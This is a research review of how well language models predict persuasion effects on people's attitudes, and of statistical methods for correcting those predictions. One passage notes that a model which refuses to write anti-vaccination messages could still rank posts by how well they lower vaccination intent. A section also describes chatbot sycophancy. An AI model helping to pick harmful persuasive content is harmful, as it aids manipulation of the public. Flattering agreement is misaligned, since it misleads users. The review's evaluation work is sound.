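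Overestimates are a problem when planning that study, because the number of participants it needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A researcher who relies on a prediction twice the true effect will recruit only a quarter of the people required. An experiment meant to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect would then have about a 29% chance. The researcher might conclude that a message doesn't work when it works as well as such messages usually do.

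The same error affects any decision with a threshold. Suppose a campaign is worth its cost if it moves people by at least 3 points, and a model predicts 5. If the model overestimates effects by a factor of two, the real effect is 2.5 points and the campaign loses money. If the model predicts only two-fifths of the effect, as in the headline study, the real effect is 12.5 points and the campaign is well worth its cost. Making the right decision therefore requires knowing whether the model overestimates or underestimates effects on that task.

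Halving every prediction is therefore not a safe rule. It would have greatly improved GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments, but it would have reduced GPT-4o-mini's prediction for question headlines from 39% of the real effect to less than 20%. The 70 experiments also provide little evidence about long conversations with an AI, and neither study gives a multiplier for them.

People with bad intentions may only need a model to rank messages by how well they work. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID. Bickley points out that even if a model refuses to write anti-vaccination messages, it could still help someone pick the most effective ones from a collection. That person wouldn't need to know whether the chosen post lowers vaccination intentions by 2 points or 4.

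## Why do models predict too little change in some tasks and too much in others?

A model can make errors in both directions without a bias towards either. If it predicted a shift of 6 points after every conversation, its predictions would be too high for opinions of presidential candidates and too low for belief in conspiracy theories. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o and Llama were given the same transcripts and erred in opposite directions. A single model can also switch from predicting too much change to predicting too little when its role changes.

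Researchers have suggested more specific causes. Some should make predictions too small, some too large, and several could do either. Researchers have tested few of these causes directly, and even fewer by measuring attitude change in points.

### Cautious guessing

Most people barely change their minds after a message or conversation, so a guess near zero is usually close. If seven of ten people don't move and the other three move up by 20 points, the average shift is 6 points, although nobody moves by 6.

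| Guess for everyone | People for whom it is exactly right | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7 | 6.0 | 11.0 | −6 |
| 6 points | 0 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 0 |

Guessing zero is right for most people and has the smaller absolute error, but it misses the average effect entirely.

Understanding people better doesn't necessarily solve this. A rater could correctly judge that each of these people has a 30% chance of moving 20 points and still answer zero every time, because zero is the most likely outcome. Guessing the most likely outcome also produces overestimates when most people move. If six of the ten moved 20 points and the rest didn't move, the average shift would be 12. A model that always guessed the most likely shift would predict 20, which is 8 points too high.

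This might explain why GPT-4o predicted too little change in the advice conversations. Shen and colleagues asked each model for a single whole number, which could be either the most likely rating or the average of the possible ones. But Gemini and Llama predicted too much change on the same task. In the study of 391 people, the simulated participants moved in small steps, which also looks more like averaging the possibilities than picking the most likely one. Cautious guessing is a plausible cause for some models, but no study appears to have isolated it.

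### The observer's stance

The best-tested cause is the role the model is given. In the ChangeMyView study by Chen and colleagues, all eight models were less likely to predict that a reply had changed the poster's view when they acted as observers than when they played the poster. Half of the replies had changed the poster's view, so an unbiased model would predict a change about half the time.

The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite classified about 80% of the replies as persuasive when it played the poster and about 20% when it played an observer. Its accuracy was almost the same in both roles, at 54% and 53%. So the role hardly affected how well Gemini could tell persuasive replies from unpersuasive ones, but Gemini greatly overestimated the number of persuasive replies as the poster and greatly underestimated it as an observer.

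When playing the poster, four of the eight models answered yes too often, three answered yes too rarely, and one got the overall rate about right. As observers, all eight answered yes too rarely. People tend to do the opposite, expecting persuasive messages to influence others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. The models' low rate of yes answers as observers therefore doesn't seem to come from this human habit.

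Whether a model predicts change too rarely depends on the sample, however. Most replies on the forum probably change nobody's mind, and a model that judges one reply at a time has no information that half of the replies in the study succeeded. An observer that predicts no change for 80% of the replies might be roughly right about the forum and wrong only about this sample. But the choice of sample can't explain the gap between the roles, because the replies were the same in each.

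Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster gives in because the argument is addressed to it directly, and that observing removes this pressure. Switching to the observer's role lowered the yes rate more for replies that contained reasoned arguments (by about 24 to 26 percentage points) than for other replies (14 to 20). This fits their explanation, but the two sets of instructions may have differed in other ways that affected the results.

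All four raters of the advice conversations were also observers, yet two of them predicted too much change. A model seems to predict less change as an observer than it would in the person's place, but its estimate can still be too high.

### Expecting people to be rational

Models also tend to predict that people will behave more rationally than they do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested this on 9,831 choices between gambles. A typical choice might be between a certain $4 and a 50% chance of $10. The gamble is worth $5 on average (its expected value), so anyone following a simple rational rule would take it, but many people would prefer the $4.

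When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. Its predictions of what monkeys would choose were less rational and closer to what people had actually chosen.

Reasoning made some models better at predicting which gambles would be more popular but worse at predicting how many people would choose them. When Llama 3 70B reasoned, its correlation with people's choices rose from 0.53 to 0.62, but its typical error in predicting the share of people who would choose a gamble also rose, from 34 to 40 percentage points. With reasoning, the models in these tests gave the same answer every time, which amounts to predicting that everyone would choose the same gamble.

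Human forecasters may share this error. People also interpret one another's choices as if they were rational, and when GPT-4o inferred people's preferences from their choices, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those made by people. A simulated person who is too rational could therefore seem convincing to researchers who read its answers.

The models in these tests date from 2024, but the tendency has not disappeared. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models that reason before answering make more rational decisions than those that don't, across model families and sizes. Bini and Jin (2026), however, find that larger or more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like people do, though the advanced models often give rational answers to questions about beliefs. Attitudes involve both beliefs and preferences, since someone's view of AI in schools depends on what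 they think it does and on what they want from a school.

None of this work measured persuasion, but the assumption that people respond only to good reasons could push a forecast either way. It will lead a forecaster to underestimate the effect of flattery and confident falsehoods, such as those that raised belief in conspiracy theories, and to overestimate the effect of sound evidence on people who hold on to their views regardless.

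Not all simulated people fit this explanation. GPT-6 Luna fits it, because in Huang's study it disputed incorrect challenges far more often than correct ones, while real users made little distinction. But the simulated targets that Moore and colleagues tested were not very rational, since they moved further in response to repetition alone than to arguments.

### Underweighting emotion

Purely emotional replies on ChangeMyView persuaded real posters more often than they persuaded the models playing those posters, which suggests that models underestimate how persuasive emotional messages are. But there were few such replies, so the share of real posters they persuaded has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

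Emotional content doesn't always lower the models' estimates. About 900 replies combined reasoned argument, emotion and an appeal to credibility, such as personal experience or expertise. Of these, 57% persuaded the real poster, and the models predicted on average that 66% would. Because there were so many of these replies, this figure is much more reliable than the one for emotion alone. Chen and colleagues also found that the models gave too much weight to credibility, which could hide it if they gave too little to emotion in a mixed reply.

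This cause probably matters little for forecasts of how far AI chatbots shift political attitudes, because the most persuasive chatbots mainly supply facts. It could matter more for charity appeals or political advertising. It may also matter for predicting what people do, since the instruction to provide facts worked less well at getting people to sign petitions.

### Expecting people to argue back

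People seem to resist an argument less when they think it comes from an AI than when they think it comes from another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's first position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

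In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino proposes that because people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind, they put less effort into defending their own view and become more open to the other side.

A model that learned about arguments mostly from people arguing with each other might miss this and predict too little change. But Tomaino's experiments tested people, not models' predictions. The closest evidence about models is Huang's finding that most simulated users push back against a chatbot more often than real users do, which could have other causes.

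Knowing that the persuader is an AI may also have only a modest effect compared with the AI's arguments. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with expert persuaders, the AI had a large effect on people who didn't know they were talking to one. Forecasters are more likely than raters to overestimate the effect of this knowledge, because a rater can see in the transcript how much the person argued with the AI.

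### Agreeableness

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. As a result, chatbots tend to agree with users too readily, which is called sycophancy. This could make simulated targets too easy to persuade, because the chatbot playing the target receives the persuader's message where it would normally receive a user's.

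The forum study fits this explanation, since all eight models became harder to persuade once they were no longer answering as the poster. GPT-4o's tendency to drift from the position it was told to defend in debates with real people fits too. But three of the eight models resisted persuasion too much even when they played the poster, and most of Huang's simulated users disagreed too often, so agreeableness can't be equally strong in every model and task.

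A good test would compare the same model before and after this training. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lyman and colleagues suggesting that problems such as sycophancy are milder in models that haven't had it. That evidence is about simulations in general, so agreeableness remains an untested explanation for why models mispredict how much attitudes change.

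### Working out the expected answer

A participant in an experiment usually reads the message among many other things that day and doesn't know what the researchers hope to find. A model may instead receive a single prompt containing a short description of a person, a message and a question, in which the message stands out most. If its training data includes thousands of experiments, the model could infer that the message is meant to change the person's answer, and so predict that it will.

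The nearest evidence comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of real Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The twins showed a strong default effect, which is people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version.

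More generally, when the published literature made a clear prediction, the twins tended to behave accordingly. Peng and colleagues think the models probably learned the results of famous experiments from their training data. This is different from inferring a researcher's aim from the prompt, but both lead to the expected answer. If journals favour striking results, a model that learned from those journals would learn exaggerated effects.

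In Li and Ji's climate study, GPT-4o-mini predicted nearly the same effect on tree planting whatever the message argued. This suggests that the model may have been responding only to the presence of a message about climate change.

Even so, this cause wouldn't always make predictions too large. The twins missed the default effect when the setting was unfamiliar, so a model could also underestimate the effect of a message unlike any in the literature.

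### Personas that are too alike

The twins' answers also varied less than those of the people they represented, with a smaller standard deviation in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 100, a twin's answer differed from its person's answer by about 25 points on average, but by only 17.5 points from the answer the model gave with no personal information and 13 points from the answer it gave with demographic details alone.

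So the hundreds of personal answers made the twins only slightly different from the model's default person. The answers improved ranking, with an average correlation between people and their twins of 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for personas built from demographics, but they didn't significantly reduce the average error. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the main test, and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave no better results overall.

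Personas that answer too much alike inflate any effect that researchers report in standard deviations. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 and the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 10, the same 4-point shift is 0.16 standard deviations for the people but 0.40 for the personas.

When simulated personas are too alike, the average change they predict in points could be too large or too small. In the earlier example, a message moves three of ten people by 20 points, for an average of 6. If ten nearly identical personas all respond, the predicted average is 20 points, and if none respond, it is zero. Simulated populations that overshoot, such as the invented personas in the environmental study, might consist largely of personas that respond, but nobody has shown that this is why they overshoot.

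The twins also trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. If a simulation has to generate the first rating as well, a simulated person may rate a statement about the benefits of AI too highly at the start and have less room to move up. That would make the predicted effect of a favourable message too small and could make the predicted effect of a critical one too large.

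The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found similar problems when it compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

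Simulated people can be too similar overall and still differ too much between groups. Suppose two equally large groups of real people have average ratings of 45 and 55, with a standard deviation of 25 within each group. If the simulated groups average 35 and 65, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group, the gap between the groups is three times as large as the real one, but the overall standard deviation is 18 instead of 25.5.

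Pew tested opinions rather than changes in opinion. If the same pattern holds for persuasion, simulations will exaggerate how differently a message affects each group and make tailored messages look more useful than they are. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments with real people, tailoring added very little.

### A different person for each message

When a researcher changes the message in a prompt, the model may also change the person it is simulating. In a real experiment, random assignment makes the groups that read different messages alike on average. A persona such as "a 30-year-old man" specifies only his age and sex, and the model fills in the rest using the whole prompt, including the message.

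Lin, Yun and colleagues give the example of two health-coaching chatbots, one of which talks about exercise in more technical terms. The same persona may become a serious athlete when talking to the technical chatbot and someone less active when talking to the other. If one simulated user is more satisfied with the advice, the reason could be the chatbot or the change of person.

Their formula for the error can be written as:

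predicted effect = effect on the same people + effect of changing the people

Suppose one group of simulated Americans reads a statement about border security and national safety, while another reads a statement about what immigrants contribute to the economy. Neither statement changes anyone's mind, but the model simulates a group that is 60% Republican and 40% Democratic after the first statement, and the reverse after the second. If 90% of the Republicans and 40% of the Democrats in each group call reducing illegal immigration a high priority, the overall share is 70% in the first group and 60% in the second. The simulation therefore shows a 10-point effect that comes entirely from the difference in party mix.

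Lin, Yun and colleagues tested six models with two statements like these. They specified only each simulated person's age and sex, showed the model one of the statements, and asked about illegal immigration. In separate runs, they asked about characteristics that the statement shouldn't affect, including race, citizenship and party. Those answers differed substantially depending on which statement the model had seen. They found similar differences in most of their tests with chatbots that recommended books and films.

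The check isn't perfect. With 30 answers per persona after each statement, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 10 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. Five of the check questions also concerned other political priorities, such as terrorism, and a statement about national security could influence people's answers to them.

The researchers then added more and more details to each persona, using the same details for both statements. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then levelled off. Fixing these details should have made little difference if the two simulated groups had been alike from the start, so this is good evidence that hidden changes in the simulated people affect the results.

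The error can be in either direction. For instance, a message that answers common doubts about vaccines may lead a model to simulate someone who has those doubts. If that person starts 10 points lower than the person simulated without the message, and the message raises support by 6 points, the predicted effect is −4. Lin, Yun and colleagues didn't compare their estimates with effects on real people, so their results don't show which direction is more common.

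They suggest that more capable models may be more prone to the problem, because they are better at inferring who would be having a given conversation. The evidence is mixed. In the film test, the people simulated by the two smallest and oldest models changed very little, but in the survey test, those simulated by the smallest model changed the most.

This problem may also help explain why simulations do better when they start from a real person's first rating. The rating supplies the attitude that matters most, so the model has less to infer from the message.

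### The causes compared

| Cause | Direction of error | Evidence | Tasks most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious guessing | Too little if most people don't move, too much if most do | Only suggested; fits GPT-4o but not Gemini or Llama | Rating transcripts |
| Observer's stance | Less change than when playing the person | Direct test by Chen and colleagues, on yes-or-no judgements | Rating messages and transcripts |
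| Expecting people to be rational | Too little for bad arguments, too much for good ones | Liu and colleagues tested gambles, not persuasion | Forecasts and simulated participants |
| Underweighting emotion | Too little for purely emotional messages | About 60 forum replies | Forecasts of emotional appeals |
| Expecting people to argue back | Too little when the persuader is an AI | Tomaino tested people, not models' predictions | Forecasts and simulated conversations |
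| Agreeableness | Too much | Only suggested; some models resist too much | Simulated participants |
| Working out the expected answer | Too much for familiar effects, too little for new ones | Indirect, from the default effect in Peng and colleagues' twins | Simulated experiments |
| Personas that are too alike | Too much in standard deviations, either way in points | Strong evidence of uniformity, none yet on persuasion | Digital twins and invented personas |
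| A different person for each message | Either | Direct test by Lin, Yun and colleagues, without human effects for comparison | Simulated experiments with short personas |

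## Can the predictions be corrected?

Researchers can correct the size of a model's predictions when they have results from real people in similar cases. If the model consistently predicts too much or too little change, multiplying its predictions by a single number removes most of the error. More elaborate methods have helped less so far. Adding simulated answers to human data has helped at most as much as recruiting about 14% more participants would. Researchers have also retrained models on human answers and given simulated people explicit beliefs, but they have mostly tested whether the results look realistic, which is a poor guide to whether the amount of attitude change is right.

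### Rescaling

The simplest correction is to compare past predictions with past results, find the multiplier that fits best, and apply it to new predictions. Suppose a model has forecast five persuasion experiments:

| Experiment | Predicted effect | Actual effect | Rescaled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 3.2 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 4.2 |
| E | 10 | 6 | 5.3 |

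The multiplier is the sum of each prediction times its result, divided by the sum of the squared predictions. This gives 124/234, or 0.53, which is the calibration slope with the constant set to zero. Multiplying the predictions by 0.53 reduces the typical error (the root mean squared error) from 3.3 points to 0.8. If the model predicts 7 points for a new experiment, the corrected forecast is 3.7.

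That forecast is less certain than an error of 0.8 suggests, because the error was measured on the same five experiments used to set the multiplier. With so few experiments, the 95% range for the new result runs from about 1 to 6.5 points, even if the new experiment resembles the old ones.

A multiplier estimated from individual answers, rather than from effects, can make the predicted effects less accurate. Hullman and colleagues describe a correction that fits a straight line, actual answer = α + β × predicted answer, to people for whom the researcher has both. If the researcher corrects both groups' answers this way and subtracts one average from the other, α cancels and the corrected effect is β times the predicted one. But β mostly reflects how well the model predicts differences between people, such as conservatives and liberals. A model could exaggerate those differences while underestimating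 a message's effect, and β would then shrink a predicted effect that was already too small.

Rescaling also can't fix a prediction that has the wrong sign. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier simulations that overestimated effects by a factor of 2 to 10 and got the direction of significant effects wrong 10% to 32% of the time. Correcting the overestimates would take multipliers anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, but no positive multiplier turns a predicted increase into a decrease. In the comparison of 156 experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Rescaling would shrink these false positives but not remove them.

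The right multiplier also depends on the task, at about 0.5 for GPT-4's survey experiments but about 2.6 for the website headlines.

### Combining human and simulated answers

Prediction-powered inference uses human answers from the new experiment itself. In its basic form:

corrected effect = model's effect on everyone + (human effect in the sample − model's effect in the sample)

Suppose a researcher has profiles of 2,000 people. A model simulates all of them, and 200 also take part in the real experiment. The model predicts an effect of 8 points among all 2,000 and 9 points among the 200, but the real effect among the 200 is 5 points. Subtracting the model's error among the 200 gives a corrected effect of 8 − (9 − 5) = 4 points for all 2,000.

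Both of the model's figures include its overestimate, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves a 1-point gap. This suggests that the 200 people made the message look slightly more effective than it is, perhaps because more of those who already agreed with it happened to be in the message group. The method therefore lowers the human estimate by a point.

Whether it should lower it by a full point depends on how good the model is. The same formula with an adjustable weight, λ, is:

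corrected effect = human effect in the sample + λ × (model's effect on everyone − model's effect in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives 4 points as before, a weight of 0.25 gives 4.75, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model and gives 5. Researchers can estimate the best weight from the human sample.

With the best weight, the gain depends on r, the correlation between real and simulated answers among people in the same condition. If n people give real answers and the model simulates N others, then:

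effective sample size = n / [1 − r² × N/(N + n)]

Hullman and colleagues report that the gains have been modest. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%, which narrows the margin of error by only 6%. Counting the predictions for the 10,000 people, it took about 86 predictions to replace one human answer. Another study used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%.

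By the formula, the 13% gain in effective sample size implies a correlation of about 0.35. Doubling the effective sample size would require a correlation of about 0.71. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built had an average correlation of 0.20 with their human counterparts, which would increase it by about 4%.

These gains are small, even though GPT-4's predicted effects correlated 0.85 with real ones across experiments, because the model's forecast of an effect's overall size cancels out in prediction-powered inference. The method relies instead on how well the model predicts which people in a group will give high answers.

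### A test on foreign-policy decisions

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It uses three tasks from an earlier study of foreign-policy decisions. The first tests whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. The second tests whether deaths make an incident seem more deliberate, and the third tests whether people think less of a proposal that comes from an adversary. These tasks measure the effects of framing and context, not of arguments, so they are only a rough guide to persuasion.

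GPT-4o played the participants, both alone and in groups that discussed the decision. In groups, the simulated effects had the same direction as the human effects in five of six comparisons. For individuals, the typical error in the uncorrected simulated effects was 0.224, averaged across tasks that used different scales. Correcting the effects with 25% of the human answers halved the error to 0.112, and using 75% reduced it to 0.038.

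Most of this improvement comes from the human answers rather than from combining them with the model's. The researchers measured error against the full human sample, so any estimate that uses more of that sample will get closer. In a separate comparison, Zhu and colleagues included estimates that used the same human answers without a model, and the table shows the mean errors.

| Share of human answers | Human answers only | With the model, estimated weight | With the model, full weight |
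|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.151 | 0.150 | 0.184 |
| 25% | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| 75% | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.035 |

Adding the model with the estimated weight, typically 0.11 or 0.12, reduced the error by less than 0.001 at every share. A rough calculation from these errors gives an r of about 0.1, which would help about as much as adding 1% more participants.

Giving the model's answers full weight was worse than leaving them out. When real and simulated answers vary equally, full weight helps only if the correlation between them (r) is above 0.5, because below that the model adds more noise than it removes.

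Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model helps more when the human sample is unrepresentative, since it can simulate the people who are missing. They drew samples with too many of one kind of person, such as conservatives or highly educated people. Across 120,000 draws, the model's full-weight adjustment was in the right direction only 53.9% of the time and reduced the error 40.7% of the time. The average error went up in all three tasks, whatever the size of the human sample. The researchers suggest that different groups may have responded similarly to the treatments, which would leave little bias for the model to correct.

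### When a model might add more

Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, warn that earlier versions of prediction-powered inference can reduce precision when the predictions are poor. Their method lets the weight given to predictions differ between conditions and kinds of participant. It also removes the part of each prediction that ordinary data such as age and education already explain, leaving what the language model learned from material a regression can't easily use, such as written answers to open questions. In simulations based on a trial of a mobile app for depression, the method gave more precise estimates than the alternatives.

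The model's main advantage seems to be that it can read text. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* cites a test on household survey data, which included no text, in which a standard machine-learning method predicted better than all thirteen language models.

In persuasion experiments, the conversation itself is the most informative text. GPT-4o's predictions from transcripts correlated 0.46 with people's actual shifts, which could improve precision as much as adding up to 27% more participants. But people who have just finished a conversation can easily rate their views again, so these predictions would be most useful for existing conversations that lack a second rating.

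van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, developed several estimators for experiments in which only some participants give real answers, along with software that helps researchers divide a budget between people and predictions. Their estimators are unbiased, which means that they would be right on average over many repetitions. Any single estimate can still be wrong. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers who have enough human data to measure the model's bias would be just as happy with the human data alone. At gains of 1% to 14%, many probably would, unless participants are expensive or hard to find.

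Researchers could gain more precision by also using the model's forecast of the effect's size. Suppose a pilot with 100 people per group finds an effect of 8 points with a standard error of 3.5, and the rescaled forecast from the earlier example is 3.7 points with a standard error of about 1. Averaging the two, weighted by their precision, gives 4.0 points. This estimate is much more precise than the pilot's alone, but it loses the protection against bias. If the past experiments were unlike the new one, the forecast could be badly wrong, and the pilot is too small to reveal the error.

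### Fine-tuning on people's answers

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further on real people's answers, instead of correcting its predictions afterwards. Kolluri and colleagues built a dataset for this, SocSci210, with 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American survey experiments. Each example contains a participant's demographic details, the material they saw, the question and their answer. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give that answer.

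The researchers trained two small open models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. Their main measure was the average distance that the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of real answers, where 1 is the full length of the scale. They also measured accuracy for individuals, which is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale.

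| Source of answers | Distance from real distribution | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B after fine-tuning | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Real answers, resampled | 0.125 | – |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen's distribution of answers was no closer to the real distribution than answers spread evenly over the scale. After fine-tuning, it was closer than GPT-4o's and about two-thirds of the way to the match achieved by resampling the real answers.

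Individual accuracy fell because the fine-tuned model reproduces the variety of people's answers instead of giving its best guess for each person. If answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, always guessing the mean gives an average error of 20 points, while drawing a random answer from the correct distribution gives an average error of 28. Drawing random answers is the right approach for simulating a population.

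Predicting the distribution of responses more accurately doesn't guarantee a more accurate estimate of the treatment effect. The effect is the difference between two groups, so errors shared by both groups cancel out, while errors in opposite directions add up.

The same problem affects the study's most impressive result. When Kolluri and colleagues trained a model on some conditions of an experiment and tested it on others, the distance fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. But if a new message moves answers by 3 points compared with the messages in the training data, a model could ignore the new message, repeat the distribution it had learned, and still have a distance of only about 0.03. Much of the gain could therefore come from learning how people usually answer the question.

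The researchers suggest that models may already predict how a message changes answers but get the starting answers wrong. If so, fine-tuning mostly corrects errors that cancel out when the effect is calculated. The study's main results compare distributions of answers rather than effects, so it remains unclear whether fine-tuning makes predicted effects more accurate.

The dataset also has far fewer effects to learn from than its 2.9 million answers. It has 5,998 combinations of condition and question. Using one condition per question as the comparison leaves about 4,800 effects, many of them from the same message on related questions. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* describes a more extreme case, in which each past trial supplied only one comparison, which was hard to detect among much larger differences between people.

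Fine-tuning on a pilot of the new experiment has a different weakness. With 50 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the pilot's estimate of the effect has a standard error of 5 points. If the true effect is 4 points, the model will learn mostly noise.

### A simulated person with explicit beliefs

Moore and colleagues tried to make simulated people change their minds more like real people do. Their system, PersuasionTrace, can represent a person's beliefs as a Bayesian network, which is a set of statements linked by probabilities. One belief linked to the statement "Social media are making people stupid" is that constant use of algorithmic feeds shortens attention spans. The more the simulated person believes this, the more they agree with the statement.

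After each message, the simulation takes three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five claims. For each claim, it estimates which beliefs the claim concerns, which way it pushes them, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility.
2. A formula raises or lowers the probability of each belief, which changes agreement with the main statement.
3. The language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

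The formula in the second step multiplies the odds of a belief. For a claim that supports the belief:

odds multiplier = 1 + (strength × relevance / 3) × 2 × (support − 0.5)

Relevance and support run from 0 to 1. Strength depends on how much the simulated person responds to the kind of appeal being made. For a claim that opposes the belief, the formula divides the odds instead.

Suppose a claim has a strength of 0.9, a relevance of 1 and a support of 0.9. The multiplier is 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24, so a belief at 50% rises to about 55%. If the main statement has a 66% probability when this belief is true and 34% when it is false, agreement with it rises from 50 to about 52. The simulated person therefore changes their mind gradually, as the claims add up.

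This structure fixes some obvious faults. Unlike the plain simulated target, the network moved less in response to bare repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, by 6.9 points. The difference between arguing for and against the same statement was 8 points, about half the difference for the plain target.

Moore and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate how human the simulated people seemed, from 0 to 100. The network scored 81, real people scored 80, and the two simulations that used only prompting scored about 64. GPT-5.4 was given the conversation and the belief rating after each message, and judged whether the replies and the changes in belief were plausible for a person. It did not compare the simulated changes with those of a matching real person, so a simulated person who moved by 5 or 15 points could seem human even if real people in the same conversation moved by 10.

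Another model rated the network as much more human than the plain simulation, but the network predicted people's beliefs hardly any better. In the experiment where 76 people reported several related beliefs, its average error was 14.3 points, compared with 14.5 for the plain simulation. Moore and colleagues treat this small difference as a pilot result.

Human ratings have little effect on how far the simulated person moves. One language model chose the beliefs, and another supplied the probabilities that link them. The divisor of 3 in the formula is fixed, and changing it to 2 would make every push 50% larger. If the simulated person moves too little or too much, researchers could rescale the pushes by fitting the divisor to real ratings. Building a network for every topic may also be impractical, and people differ in which beliefs matter to them.

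### Rules for updating beliefs

Another approach is to give the model a mathematical rule for changing its mind. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) took several such rules from psychology and economics and wrote them into the models' instructions. The models played the role of a court hearing evidence from real trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

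Suppose the court starts with a 50% belief that the defendant is guilty, then hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if not. Four of the rules work as follows:

| Rule | How it works | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Multiplies the odds by 4 | 80% |
| Conservative | Goes part of the way to the Bayesian answer (here, half) | 65% |
| Motivated | As above, but how far depends on how much the person wants to keep their old belief | 50% to 80% |
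| Grether's | Raises the starting odds to the power α and the 4 to the power β (here, α = 1 and β = 0.5) | 67% |

Large models could follow these rules approximately, but the order of the evidence affected their verdicts even when they were told to follow the Bayesian rule, under which order shouldn't matter. Small models often failed. Cheng and colleagues then trained three small models to follow the rules, which reduced their errors by an average of 26.5% when the rules had unfamiliar settings. The errors were measured against the equations' answers, so the training made the models better at following the rules, which people may not follow.

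The test against people used 56,623 real cases from 446 court sessions. The researchers estimated α and β for each session from its verdicts, then gave these values to the model. Stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 5% to 9% more often with these values than with a description of the judge's persona. The comparison favours the α and β values, since only they drew on the session's own verdicts. A verdict is also a yes-or-no decision, so a model can match it without getting the size of the belief change right.

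Grether's rule offers a promising way to correct the size of predicted shifts. If a simulated person moves from 50 to 80 where real people move to 65, setting β to about 0.45 would lower the prediction to 65. Unlike multiplying the shift itself, this cannot push a rating past 0 or 100. But researchers would have to estimate β from people's ratings in similar conversations, and no study appears to have tried this for attitude change.

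### How similar the human data must be

All these methods need human data from cases that resemble the new one in more than topic. If a model predicted 6 points for both experiments on universal basic income, its prediction would need a multiplier of 2 for the open argument and less than 0.2 for the arguments slipped into other conversations. The persuader, the length of the conversation, people's starting views and the time of the second rating could all matter as much as how openly the argument is made.

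*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* also finds that fine-tuning has worked when the training data were similar to what the model had to predict. Opinion models worked when their training surveys covered the same population and used the same question formats, and behavioural models worked when they predicted how new people would act on familiar tasks. The study's own training data were not similar enough to its two vaccination trials, and its pilot was too small.

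Random selection is the most reliable way to get similar data. Hullman and colleagues describe work by Manning and Horton, who defined a complete set of scenarios, tested a random sample of them on people, and used separate parts of that sample to choose their prompts and to measure accuracy. Similarly, a campaign with 200 draft messages could test 40 at random, fit a multiplier to 20 of them and check it on the other 20. The error on those last 20 would be a fair estimate of the error on the 160 untested messages.

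A correction also applies only to the model and instructions it was fitted for. When a new model comes out, researchers can fit a new multiplier by having it predict the results of the old experiments, without recruiting anyone. But if those results were in its training data, its predictions will look more accurate than they would be for a new experiment, and the multiplier will be too close to 1. Researchers therefore need some human results that the new model can't have seen.

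## Can one model forecast another model's effect on the public?

A language model can help evaluators decide which AI systems to test on people, but it can't yet replace those tests. Simulated effects usually need rescaling, and nobody knows the right multiplier for a new system until people have talked to it. The effect on the public also depends on how many people have these conversations, which even a perfect forecast of one conversation's effect wouldn't cover.

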